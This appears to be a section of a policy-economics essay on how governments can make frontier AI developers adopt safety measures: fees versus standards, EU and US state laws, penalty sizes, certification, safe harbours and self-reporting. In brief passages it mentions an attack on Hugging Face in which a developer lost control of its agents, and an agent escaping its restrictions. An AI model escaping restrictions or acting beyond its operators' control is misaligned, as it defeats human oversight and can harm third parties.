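A government could also charge developers that fall short of a safety level instead of requiring them to meet it. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows which approach does less damage when officials do not know what compliance will cost.

Suppose officials expect each unit of safety to cost $10m more than the one before, so that the tenth costs about $100m, but the actual cost of every unit could be $20m higher or $20m lower. They can require ten units or charge a developer $100m for each unit it falls short of 15. Under the fee, the developer buys eight units if costs are high and 12 if they are low. Under the standard, it buys ten in both cases.

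| What another unit of safety is worth to the public | Average loss from the fee | Average loss from the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Always $100m | 0 | $20m |
| $100m at ten units, and $40m less for each unit after that | $64m | $4m |

In general, the fee's advantage over the standard is

σ²·(c − b)/(2c²)

where σ² is the variance of the officials' error about costs (400 here), c is how quickly the cost of another unit rises (10), and b is how quickly its benefit falls (0 or 40). The fee is better when c is larger than b. Uncertainty about benefits does not affect the choice unless it is related to uncertainty about costs.

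A fee is attractive for frequent small errors, because each further reduction is worth about as much as the last. A fixed standard suits precautions that are useless until they are nearly complete, such as security against foreign intelligence services. If that security proved unexpectedly expensive, a developer facing a fee might pay it and leave the last weakness in place. A fee also requires officials to measure how safe a developer is, while under a standard they can simply specify a precaution.

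### The laws that legislators have passed

The main laws that set compulsory safety duties for frontier developers include the EU's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Two of these four have not yet taken effect.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | All providers; strictest rules for models posing "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Document models; at the top tier, test them, reduce systemic risks, secure them and report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office, which can demand information and evaluate models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
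| California SB 53 | Developers using more than 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500m revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish reports on models; report incidents within 15 days | State officials; no compulsory audit | $1m per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours and help pay for oversight | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; no compulsory audit | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
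| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | Yearly independent audit of large developers, from 2028 | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 1 January 2027 |

The European rules require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can judge whether they have done enough. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. The state laws rely more on disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as requiring developers to disclose how they manage risk, be more open about the thresholds they use for catastrophic risk, and report certain incidents. Each developer largely decides which precautions to promise.

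Legislators weakened both California's and New York's laws before they were final. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly records that amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10m to $1m and gave developers with revenue below $500m lighter duties. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law. They cut the maximum penalties from $10m and $30m to $1m and $3m, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final law also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that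 were in earlier drafts.

Illinois restored the audit requirement with SB 315, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. Audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, according to Wilson Sonsini. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, which is easier than judging whether its models are safe. Illinois also protects employees who report safety concerns, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

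By December 2026 there was little enforcement to judge. New York and Illinois could not yet penalise anyone. California's attorney general had been able to seek penalties for eleven months, and the European Commission had been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for only four months.

The summer's break-ins suggest that the effect of compulsory standards will depend heavily on how they define a reportable incident. The California State Assembly's analysis also records that legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, may fall outside those categories, although it was a clear warning that a developer had lost control of its agents.

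### Are the penalties large enough?

A developer that cares only about profit obeys a rule if

C < d·F

where C is the cost of complying, d is the chance that officials detect and punish a breach, and F is the penalty. Take an invented developer with $60bn of yearly revenue, for which delaying a release by a month costs $0.5bn. The law requires a month of safety testing that the developer would rather skip.

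| Penalty | Amount | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of turnover, the EU maximum | $1.8bn | About 28% |
| 1.5% of turnover | $0.9bn | About 56% |
| $1m a day for 30 days | $30m | Even certainty is not enough |
| A later violation in New York or Illinois | $3m | Even certainty is not enough |
| One violation in California | $1m | Even certainty is not enough |

At this developer's scale, a $1m fine costs about as much as an hour and a half of delay. Even the $30m maximum in New York's original law would have cost less than two days of delay. A state could raise the total by counting one decision as many violations, but it would need 500 violations at $1m each to match the cost of the delay.

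The same small fines may be enough to enforce most of the duties in the state laws. If publishing a safety framework costs $0.5m, a $1m fine deters a developer from skipping it as long as the chance of punishment is above 50%. That chance should be high because anyone can see whether a developer has published a framework. It is much harder to see whether its engineers follow the framework, and following it costs more than publishing it.

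Audits help by raising the chance of detection, but only if the penalty is large enough. If an audit raises that chance from 10% to 50%, the expected European fine rises from $180m to $900m, which is enough to make the developer accept the delay. The expected fine for one violation in California would rise from $0.1m to $0.5m, which is too little to change the developer's decision. Europe has the large fine and Illinois has the compulsory audit, so either law deters developers less than a law with both would. The two laws may still reinforce each other, because officials in Brussels could read redacted copies of the Illinois audits. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that developers must publish these copies within 30 days.

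Besides fining a provider, the Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. If Europe supplied a fifth of the developer's revenue, three months without European sales would cost it $3bn of revenue, and a 17% chance of that loss would justify the month of testing. If a breach is made public, it could also frighten customers or help victims in court. These threats probably matter more to a rich American developer than the state fines do. But officials must be willing to carry them out, and withdrawing a popular model would also hurt the businesses that depend on it.

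### Common objections to compulsory standards

Regulators know less than the firms they regulate, so they may require the wrong precautions. The state laws address this problem by letting developers write their own frameworks and then holding them to what they wrote. *California SB 53* (2025) expresses the hope that developers will take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which a uniform rule could not achieve. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a large developer can be penalized for not following its own framework.

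Penalizing developers for breaking their own frameworks gives them another reason to leave out numbers, and the voluntary frameworks were already short on numbers. A developer that promises three months of testing and stops after two has plainly violated its framework, but a violation is hard to prove if it promised only "appropriate" testing. New York may be able to reduce this problem because its Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

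Developers may also treat a legal minimum as all they need to do. In the earlier example, the large developer spends $50m under the standard alone and $70m when it can also be sued. The remedy is to keep lawsuits available. Private citizens cannot sue for a breach of the New York and Illinois laws, according to Wilson Sonsini, but victims can normally still sue for negligence. Even then, a weak standard could weaken their case if a developer persuades a jury that meeting the legal minimum was reasonable.

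Rules also go out of date. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ training operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold meant for the most capable models may soon cover many ordinary ones. It could also miss a dangerous model trained with fewer operations. California requires its technology department to recommend updated definitions every year, but they take effect only if legislators adopt them.

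A post on the blog of the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) calls this the "pacing problem" of regulation. It proposes making frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them cannot pay for, much as nuclear operators share the cost of a large accident. This rule would not go out of date, because it does not prescribe specific precautions, but careful developers would again pay for another company's mistake.

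Fixed compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. If reports and audits cost $10m a year, that is 2% of revenue for a developer earning $500m, but less than 0.02% for one earning $60bn. The $500m threshold protects most start-ups, but a small company that builds a dangerous model also escapes the main duties. New York originally identified large developers by computing power, which is a better measure of danger than revenue, but later switched to revenue. Choosing a threshold means trading off competition against safety, since no threshold based on size will pick out only the dangerous developers.

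Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument is a partial answer to the worry about entry. A start-up that fears an unpredictable lawsuit may prefer a clear rule that reduces its liability, even if the rule costs money to follow.

The last common objection is that developers will move abroad. Crowell & Moring point out that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are available to people in those states, and a compulsory fund could do the same. This works less well against a foreign company with few customers in America or Europe, and a government may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in its territory. A developer could also keep its most capable model for its own use. Illinois tries to address this by requiring frameworks to cover risks from internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The risk is real, since the model behind the Hugging Face attack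 was unreleased.

### When a weak rule is worse than none

A standard can make a product less safe if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it to a particular use, such as medicine. The two companies first agree how to split the revenue, which rises with the product's safety. The developer then invests in safety, and the specialist decides how much to add. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it contributes.

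In the simplest version, with revenue split equally, each company contributes 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Suppose a law then requires the specialist's finished product to reach at least 0.49. Even though the product already exceeds this minimum, the developer can now contribute nothing and leave the specialist to meet it alone. The developer gives up a little revenue but saves everything it would have spent on safety.

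| Rule | Developer's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The loss of safety is tiny in this case but can be larger. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect because the developer would lose too much revenue by doing nothing. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety.

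When the law sets a high enough minimum for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they would without a law. They could not get this result by promising it to each other, because the specialist's promise would not be credible without the law. Once the developer had done its share, the specialist would earn most by stopping at 0.75 instead of 1. That would leave the developer with a profit of 0.125, less than if neither had promised anything.

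Laufer and colleagues prove that both effects occur in every one-specialist version of this simple game in which the two companies share revenue. They also solved almost 50,000 versions in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. Rules backfired when they required slightly less safety than already existed and placed most of the burden on the specialist. The rules that benefited both companies burdened them roughly equally.

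This seems to contradict Tsoy's finding that a minimum standard never lowers total safety. The difference probably comes from when the companies bargain. In Tsoy's model, they agree on a fee after the provider has done its safety training, so a provider that did none would have to accept a lower fee. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer secures its share of the revenue before it does any safety work. A contract that tied the developer's payment to its safety work might therefore prevent the backfiring without changing the law.

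The model assumes that customers pay more for safety, that companies always obey the law, and that a single number can describe a product's safety. It also leaves out harm to people who never bought the product. It is therefore more informative about a hospital's chatbot than about an engineered pandemic, because customers may pay nothing extra for protection against a pandemic and the specialist may have no useful precaution to add.

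For ordinary products, the practical lesson is to avoid weak rules that apply only to the businesses adapting a model. The state frontier laws avoid this mistake because they regulate the model's developer. The EU AI Act regulates both developers and the businesses that adapt their models, with separate duties for systems in high-risk uses such as hiring. Laufer and colleagues' result also suggests that a developer might ask for regulation to bind its business customers as well as its rivals.

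## Can joining be voluntary and the duties still bind?

If a safety scheme is voluntary, the government has to make joining worthwhile for developers. It can offer them customers' trust, protection from lawsuits or lighter supervision. But the scheme makes models safer only if members do something they would otherwise have skipped, and the most dangerous developer may still refuse to join.

### Certificates for safe models

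Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that sellers may reveal how good their products are even when no law makes them. This works only if buyers can verify the sellers' claims and notice when a seller stays silent.

Suppose customers would pay $300m a year for developer X's model, $200m for Y's and $100m for Z's if they knew how safe each one was. Independent tests are free, and each developer decides whether to publish its result. For each model without a published result, customers pay the average value of all such models.

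| Round | Who has published | Price for each silent developer | Who publishes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | $200m | X, to get $300m |
| 2 | X | $150m | Y, to get $200m |
| 3 | X and Y | $100m | Nobody, since Z would gain nothing |

Z never publishes, but customers can work out that its model is the least safe.

The insurance fund for developers A, B, C and D unravelled in the same way, with the safest firm rejecting a price based on the average and leaving the group. A had to go without cover because it couldn't prove that its risk was low, whereas X earns more by leaving because it can prove that its model is safe. A certificate that insurers trusted would let A prove its low risk.

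Publishing the results increases the reward for improving safety, although it does not by itself make any model safer, and customers still pay $600m in total. Suppose Z could match Y's safety by spending $60m a year. If nobody publishes, this raises the average price from $200m to about $233m, so Z gains only $33m and doesn't make the improvement. If developers publish, Z gains $100m and makes it.

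Expensive tests stop the process early. If a test costs $60m, X still publishes, but Y stays silent because it would keep $140m after paying for the test and $150m without it. If the test costs more than $100m, nobody takes it.

Customers may also fail to notice that a developer has published no test results. Suppose a test costs $30m and half of all customers assume that a silent developer is average. Y then stays silent, because it earns $175m that way and only $170m by publishing. Alan Mathios found a similar pattern among salad dressings in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000). Before American law required nutrition labels, low-fat dressings carried them and most fattier ones did not. Once labels were compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost market share, so some buyers had evidently not guessed what a missing label meant.

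Businesses buying AI models may be more alert than shoppers buying salad dressing. But if a test measures whether a model could help someone make a virus, customers may pay developers X, Y and Z the same whatever the results, in which case no developer has a commercial reason to run the test. Voluntary certificates are therefore better suited to preventing wrong answers and data leaks than catastrophes, unless a government or an insurer makes the certificates valuable.

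### Illinois's proposed legal shield

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026, offered developers an unusually generous safe harbour, which is legal protection for a company that meets stated conditions. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms". These are disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or do at least $1bn of property damage. They must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. This protection would not have covered a developer that caused the harm intentionally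 or recklessly.

To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on the model. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of topics like testing, risk thresholds and security. The developer chose its own thresholds and could redact trade secrets. It had to explain whether and how it would use outside evaluators, but didn't have to use any. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the safety requirements of the EU's code of practice or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

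In the earlier example, spending $0.5bn on care cuts the yearly probability of a $100bn accident from 2% to 1%. Under an ordinary negligence rule, a developer with $100bn of assets takes that care, but one with $20bn does not.

| Rule | Care by the $20bn developer | Care by the $100bn developer | Expected yearly harm from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, no shield | None | $0.5bn | $3bn |
| Shield for publishing documents | None | None | $4bn |
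| Shield for taking the care | None | $0.5bn | $3bn |

If publishing the documents costs $5m, the shield saves the richer developer a net $495m a year, because it no longer needs to spend $500m on care to avoid liability. The public gets the documents but faces an extra $1bn of expected harm. The poorer developer behaves as before, but its potential victims lose $400m a year in expected compensation. A court might call a developer reckless for knowingly skipping such a worthwhile precaution, so the danger is greatest where a developer has carelessly underestimated the risk.

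Requiring the care itself would avoid the damage but achieve little under a negligence rule, because a careful developer already escapes liability. It could help under strict liability, where a developer with $30bn of assets would otherwise skip the care and expect to pay $0.6bn a year in damages. The developer would accept complete protection from liability in return for spending $0.5bn on care. Victims could no longer sue it, but they would be better off on average, because expected harm would fall by $1bn and expected compensation by only $0.6bn.

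The Illinois bill's liability shield starts at $1bn of damage, so the bill would have removed liability for many accidents that the richest developers could pay for in full. A defender of the bill could say that lawsuits barely deter catastrophes because no developer could pay for the worst ones, but that argument doesn't apply to these smaller accidents.

The bill stalled. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists committee deadlines but no committee vote, and the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026. Illinois instead passed SB 315, which requires audits.

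### What remained of California's safe harbour

California's SB 813 began as a similar bargain, but before it passed it lost nearly all the legal protection it had offered companies. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes the original idea, in which companies could choose to have an independent verification organisation certify that they met a heightened standard of care, and would get some protection from lawsuits in return. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

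In the March 2025 version of the bill, certification was a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) objected that immunity weakens the incentive to take care and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. It also doubted the certifiers' independence, because they would have audited their own ties to the industry and the attorney general could not have changed their plans for assessing developers.

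By May 2025, California's SB 813 would have given certified developers only a rebuttable presumption that they had taken reasonable care, so a victim could still win by proving otherwise (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). Later versions dropped the presumption, according to the digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final bill on 9 September 2026. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the developer's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court can weigh the audit as evidence, but a developer with a good audit may still lose.

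The three versions would have given developers very different reasons to buy an audit. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of an accident that leads to a $5bn claim, would normally have a 60% chance of losing the case, and can buy an audit for $10m a year. The chances of losing after an audit are invented.

| Version | Effect of the certificate or audit in court | Chance of losing after an audit | Yearly saving | Worth $10m? |
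|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence | 0 | $30m | Yes |
| May 2025 | Presumption of reasonable care | 30% | $15m | Yes |
| Signed law | Relevant evidence | 50% | $5m | No |

Stronger protection would attract more developers but leave them with less reason to do anything beyond what the certifier requires. The signed law avoids that problem but may attract few members. A developer that expects a bad result has even less reason to join.

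However, joining may become cheaper. The law requires California officials to accept audits done for similar requirements where practicable. From 2028, large developers will need a yearly audit in Illinois, and adapting it for California might cost only $1m, in which case the $5m saving would justify joining. But the Illinois audit checks whether a developer complies with the rules on safety frameworks, so it may not include the risk assessment needed in California.

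*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has until 2028 to decide who qualifies as a verifier. BSA, a software trade association, warned that the scheme could lead people to expect a state-designated verifier even where other checks would work better. If customers or insurers came to expect one, developers would have a stronger reason to join than the small advantage in court.

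### The EU's voluntary route to a binding duty

European law requires developers of general-purpose models to meet its safety duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of the most advanced models.

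The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta are not on the list. Meta announced its refusal to sign on 18 July 2025, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025), but it joined a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content in July 2026 (Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*).

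Companies that sign the code get less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission promises only that signatories may use the code to demonstrate compliance, so UGGC Avocats goes too far in describing this as a presumption of compliance.

A developer that refuses to join the code takes on more work. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), it must report the measures it has taken and explain why they are enough, for instance by comparing them with the code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models for testing. Refusing does not raise the maximum fine.

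Suppose following the code costs a developer $50m a year, while a developer that refuses to sign must pay for its own safety measures and spend another $20m proving compliance. A developer whose own measures would cost $40m signs, because refusing would cost $60m in total. One whose own measures would cost $25m refuses, because its total is $45m and it saves $5m. It may have found a cheaper way to be just as safe, or it may be doing less, so officials have reason to examine refusers more closely.

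This arrangement handles refusal better than a voluntary fund, where a developer's obligations end when it leaves. A developer that refuses to sign the code still has the same legal duties. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but they keep those duties too.

Whether safety improves depends on how well officials check. The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that some concerned safety and security, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks. If the answers are inadequate, officials can test a model themselves. Mätzler sees the requests as the end of a very cooperative period of supervision in *Takeaways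 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Companies that sign still face scrutiny. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more information on how many safety incidents they had recently had, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify those claims.

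### Choosing a private regulator

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments license private companies to regulate AI. A government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper ways of achieving the results. The FRONTIER Act would similarly make the largest developers hire a licensed verifier.

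Developers cannot legally stay out of such a market, but they can look for the most lenient regulator. Suppose a regulator earns $2m a year from each client, and would attract two of the five developers if it were strict but all five if it were lenient. Leniency would then earn it an extra $6m a year. If its licence is worth $50m, the government needs at least a 12% chance each year of catching it and revoking the licence to deter leniency. But leniency might also save each developer $30m a year on precautions. If each of the five secretly paid the regulator an extra $10m, the regulator would gain $56m from being lenient, so even certain loss of the licence would not deter it.

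Field evidence suggests that this danger is real. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied private auditors who measured pollution at factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment, researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

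Random assignment would remove much of the temptation to be lenient in an AI scheme too, but developers could then no longer choose their regulator, and that choice creates the market. A compromise would be to let regulators compete for licences and then assign the licensed regulators to developers. Under California's new law, which is less strict, a developer chooses its verifier and pays it at market rates, but payment may not depend on the result. A verifier that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please its client.

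Publishing the findings would make leniency easier to spot. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) quotes an Anthropic framework under which evaluators would see an unredacted risk report and publish a review of it, including any disagreement with the developer's conclusions.

Hadfield and Clark's idea also depends on results that a government can measure. Officials could count crashes by self-driving cars and revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients' cars crashed too often. But they can't wait for an engineered pandemic before judging a regulator, so for catastrophic risks they would have to assess each regulator's methods. With only about five frontier developers, checking the regulators properly may be almost as much work as checking the developers directly.

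### Rewards for exceeding a minimum

Developers that meet a minimum standard usually have no reason to exceed it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, by Marco Bornstein and colleagues (2024), proposes adding a competition. Developers submit their models to a regulator, which bars any that fall below a safety floor. The regulator then compares each approved model with a randomly chosen rival and rewards the developer of the safer one, perhaps with a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an all-pay auction because developers spend money on safety whether or not they win.

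Suppose reaching the floor costs two developers $100m each, and the safer one gets faster approval. Each knows what this would be worth to itself, v, but knows only that its rival's value is equally likely to be anything from zero to $60m. In equilibrium, each spends this much above the floor (in millions of dollars):

v²/120

A developer that values the reward at $30m spends an extra $7.5m, and one that values it at $60m spends an extra $30m. The average extra spending per developer is $10m. No developer loses by competing, because it can always stop at the floor.

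Bornstein and colleagues report that, in their model, their auction raised safety by about 20% and participation by about 15% compared with a simple minimum standard. The model assumes that spending more always makes an AI system measurably safer, but developers might concentrate on whatever the regulator's tests measure.

A developer is most likely to stay out if releasing its model is worth less than the cost of reaching the floor. This is a good result if the developer abandons the model, but it might use the model internally instead. Rewarding only the safer of two models could also discourage developers from sharing safety research, since helping a rival would reduce their own chance of winning the reward. Rewarding every model that exceeds a higher standard would avoid this problem, but officials would have to choose that standard.

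### Holding companies to their public promises

A developer can decline to make a safety promise, but making a false one may be illegal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deception without a law written for AI. National Law Review notes that the White House accord names no agency to supervise it. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the FTC might be able to punish companies that break their commitments because they made them publicly.

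The commission would probably find some promises easier to enforce than others. It generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. A company's claim to have hired an external auditor is plainly false if it hasn't hired one. It is harder to show that a company lacked "robust" controls, or that customers chose its chatbot because of a promise about pandemics.

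Penalties for a first deception are also limited. A 2021 Supreme Court decision removed the FTC's main way of recovering money directly in court. The agency usually obtains an order first and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook, for example, accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed to pay $5bn in 2019 for violating it. A seven-year delay is long in frontier AI, but a $5bn penalty is large enough to make a company careful once it is under an order.

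This kind of enforcement makes precise promises more reliable but, like the state laws, gives developers a reason to make vague ones instead. A developer could also withdraw a promise openly before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Cato points out that a new company that never signed the accord might face no consequences for ignoring it, unless courts treated the accord as the industry's normal standard of care. The FTC can therefore help hold careful developers to their promises, but it cannot hold a reckless developer to promises that only others made.

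### Leniency for developers that report incidents

A regulator can also reduce penalties for companies that report their own failures. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, 1994) shows that this need not weaken deterrence, as long as companies that report pay only slightly less than the fine they would expect if they stayed silent.

The invented developer with $60bn of revenue could face a European fine of $1.8bn. If officials would discover only one in ten hidden breaches, staying silent has an expected cost of $180m, so the developer will report a breach if the fine for a reported one is just under $180m. It still expects to pay almost as much for a breach, so it has nearly the same reason to prevent one, and officials spend less on investigation. If officials waived the fine completely for reported breaches, the developer would report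 them, but the fine would no longer deter it from committing them.

Reporting may also cost the developer customers or lead to lawsuits. If publicity would cost it $50m, reporting saves it money only if the fine for reporting is below $135m. Under California's law, where the penalty for one violation is at most $1m, even a complete waiver would not be enough, because silence would cost the developer about $5m on average and reporting would cost it $50m. Leniency gives developers little reason to report where penalties are small, so states that want more voluntary reports might first need larger fines.

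Keeping reports confidential would reduce the harm that publicity does to those who report. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver gives pilots a reason to report near misses, but it does not protect the worst conduct because it excludes accidents and crimes.

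A similar programme could be useful for AI incidents that developers aren't required to report, such as an agent that escapes its restrictions but harms nobody. A reckless developer would be the least likely to take part, especially if it rarely looked for such incidents. Removing names would also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but so few companies train frontier models that competitors could often guess which one had reported an incident.
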